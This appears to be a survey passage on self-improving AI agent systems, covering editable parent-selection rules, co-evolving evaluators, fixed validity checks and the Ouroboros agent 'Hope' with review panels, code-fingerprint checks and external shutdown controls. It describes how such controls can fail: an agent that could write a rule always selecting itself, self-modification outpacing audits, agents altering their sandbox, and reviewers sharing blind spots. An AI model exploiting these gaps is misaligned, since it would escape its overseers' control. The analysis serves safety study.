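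In the experiment with an editable parent-selection rule, the newest agent in the archive chose the parents, starting with a rule that picked them at random. The table shows each method's average score on paper review and robotics over five runs.

| Rule for choosing parents | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Editable, initially random | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
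| Fixed rule written by the designers | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

The differences in score are not statistically significant, and the intervals do not show whether an editable rule makes scores less repeatable. The interval for the editable rule is 0.125 wide, which is five times as wide as the interval for random choice but narrower than the interval for the designers' rule, which is 0.202 wide.

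The new rules were partly predictable. Within a few iterations, every run produced a variant of a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. Later versions varied more. Some adjusted the amount of exploration to the size of the archive, and others explored more when progress slowed.

Letting agents rewrite the parent-selection rule does remove one useful limit, though. Under the fixed rule, an agent cannot choose itself as the next parent. In this experiment, the newest agent could in principle write a rule that always selected itself, whatever its score. Zhang and colleagues do not report that any agent did so.

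They warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards such as sandboxing may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They also warn that agents may reproduce or amplify biases in the human decisions they learn from. Yet they describe letting agents change more of the fixed parts as future work, eventually including the execution environment and the hardware. Letting agents change the execution environment could remove the most dependable bound in the current design, the sandbox's limit on their effects.

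### Releasing the evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge, so the search can work on tasks that have no benchmark, such as writing a scientific paper. The evaluators are also AI agents, and only the scoring and orchestration code stays fixed.

The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents, while the search develops possible replacements.
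2. The search tests these replacements on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a replacement takes over only if it has a better estimated score than the current evaluator.
4. The system then erases the results that depended on the old evaluator, but keeps the agents.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy that accounts for how many examples an evaluator has judged. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 12 examples gets about 51%, while one that is right on 45 of 60 gets about 65%, although both are right 75% of the time.

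The anchor can provide a real bound. Write Q for an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the true value. If the evaluator with the highest estimate takes over, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If accuracy estimates are within 3 percentage points of the true values, a replacement evaluator can be at most 6 points less accurate than its predecessor. This bound holds before anyone knows what the new evaluator will be, but it covers only accuracy on the anchor, not what agents will do to score well with the new evaluator.

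The bound also depends on keeping the same criterion. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues gave reviewers an extra reward for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The selected reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, whereas a reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The selected reviewer was less accurate on the anchor than the comparison reviewer, because the search no longer rewarded only accuracy.

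A new evaluator makes the path of the search harder to predict. After each replacement that Iacob and colleagues tracked, the ranking of agents in the archive changed and did not return to its old order. An observer would therefore have to recalculate each agent's chance of selection after the change. Scores from different epochs are also hard to compare, since a rise may come from a better agent or a more lenient evaluator. Gong and colleagues suggest testing saved agents with both evaluators to distinguish the two causes.

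A search can change what it rewards without making its results less repeatable. Iacob and colleagues kept the scoring method fixed but made a walking robot's training task harder over time by placing larger obstacles in front of it. Scores on a final jumping test had a standard deviation of 0.053, compared with 0.128 for searches with a fixed task. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, while only three of the five with a fixed task did.

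The paper's ethics statement covers scientific publishing, not self-modification. Iacob and colleagues warn that people could flood peer review with generated papers or use automated reviewers in place of human judgment. They did not submit any generated papers to a journal or conference.

### Searching without task scores

ELITE goes further by removing task scores from the search, so the agents have no benchmark to game while they evolve. Ren and colleagues instead keep a fixed set of automatic checks that test whether a new version runs, has the required interfaces and changes only permitted parts of the code. Before a version replaces the current agent, it must also pass short trials of its tools and main program.

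Without these checks, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the first agent's 62.7%. In one run of ten generations, only five new versions replaced their predecessors, and two of those five scored worse than the agent they replaced. The checks therefore protect basic function but don't guarantee progress. The check that limits which code a version may change can still allow a harmful edit.

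Ren and colleagues acknowledge that performance can fluctuate between accepted versions and that longer runs need more study. They suggest adding an archive, which would give the system other agents to continue from if the current one turned out to be flawed.

### A single reviewed lineage

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code in a single lineage, with a review before each change takes effect. The longest public experiment is an agent called Hope. By August 2026 it had been running for 161 days, and its lineage included 1,085 self-modifications. Hope talks to people through seven channels, including email and Telegram, and decides for itself which of their suggestions to follow.

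A panel of language models reviews each proposed change and recently blocked 63.5% of them. The system takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed code before and after the review and cancels the change if the two differ, so that the agent adopts the same code the reviewers approved.

Several controls lie outside the code that the agent normally edits. A separate program can stop all the agent's processes before the agent handles the shutdown command, and the agent cannot raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. The operators can restore an earlier version of the agent. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the agent did not resist a shutdown in any recorded episode.

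Ouroboros treats the choice of model as a safety risk in its own right, because switching to another company's model may change an agent's abilities, refusals and costs while users see the same interface. It therefore handles such a switch as an audited configuration change. In the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, replacing only the model changed the same scaffold's score by 26.5 points.

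Razzhigaev and colleagues ran benchmark tests on frozen copies of Hope with self-modification switched off. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but they apply to those copies and not to Hope itself, which kept changing on a separate lineage.

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the language-model reviewers may share blind spots with the agent, and that one setting skips the review of the whole codebase. If one accepted change in 1,000 contained a serious flaw that the reviewers missed, there would be a 66% chance of at least one such flaw among 1,085 changes. In a single lineage, every later version would inherit that flaw until somebody removed it.
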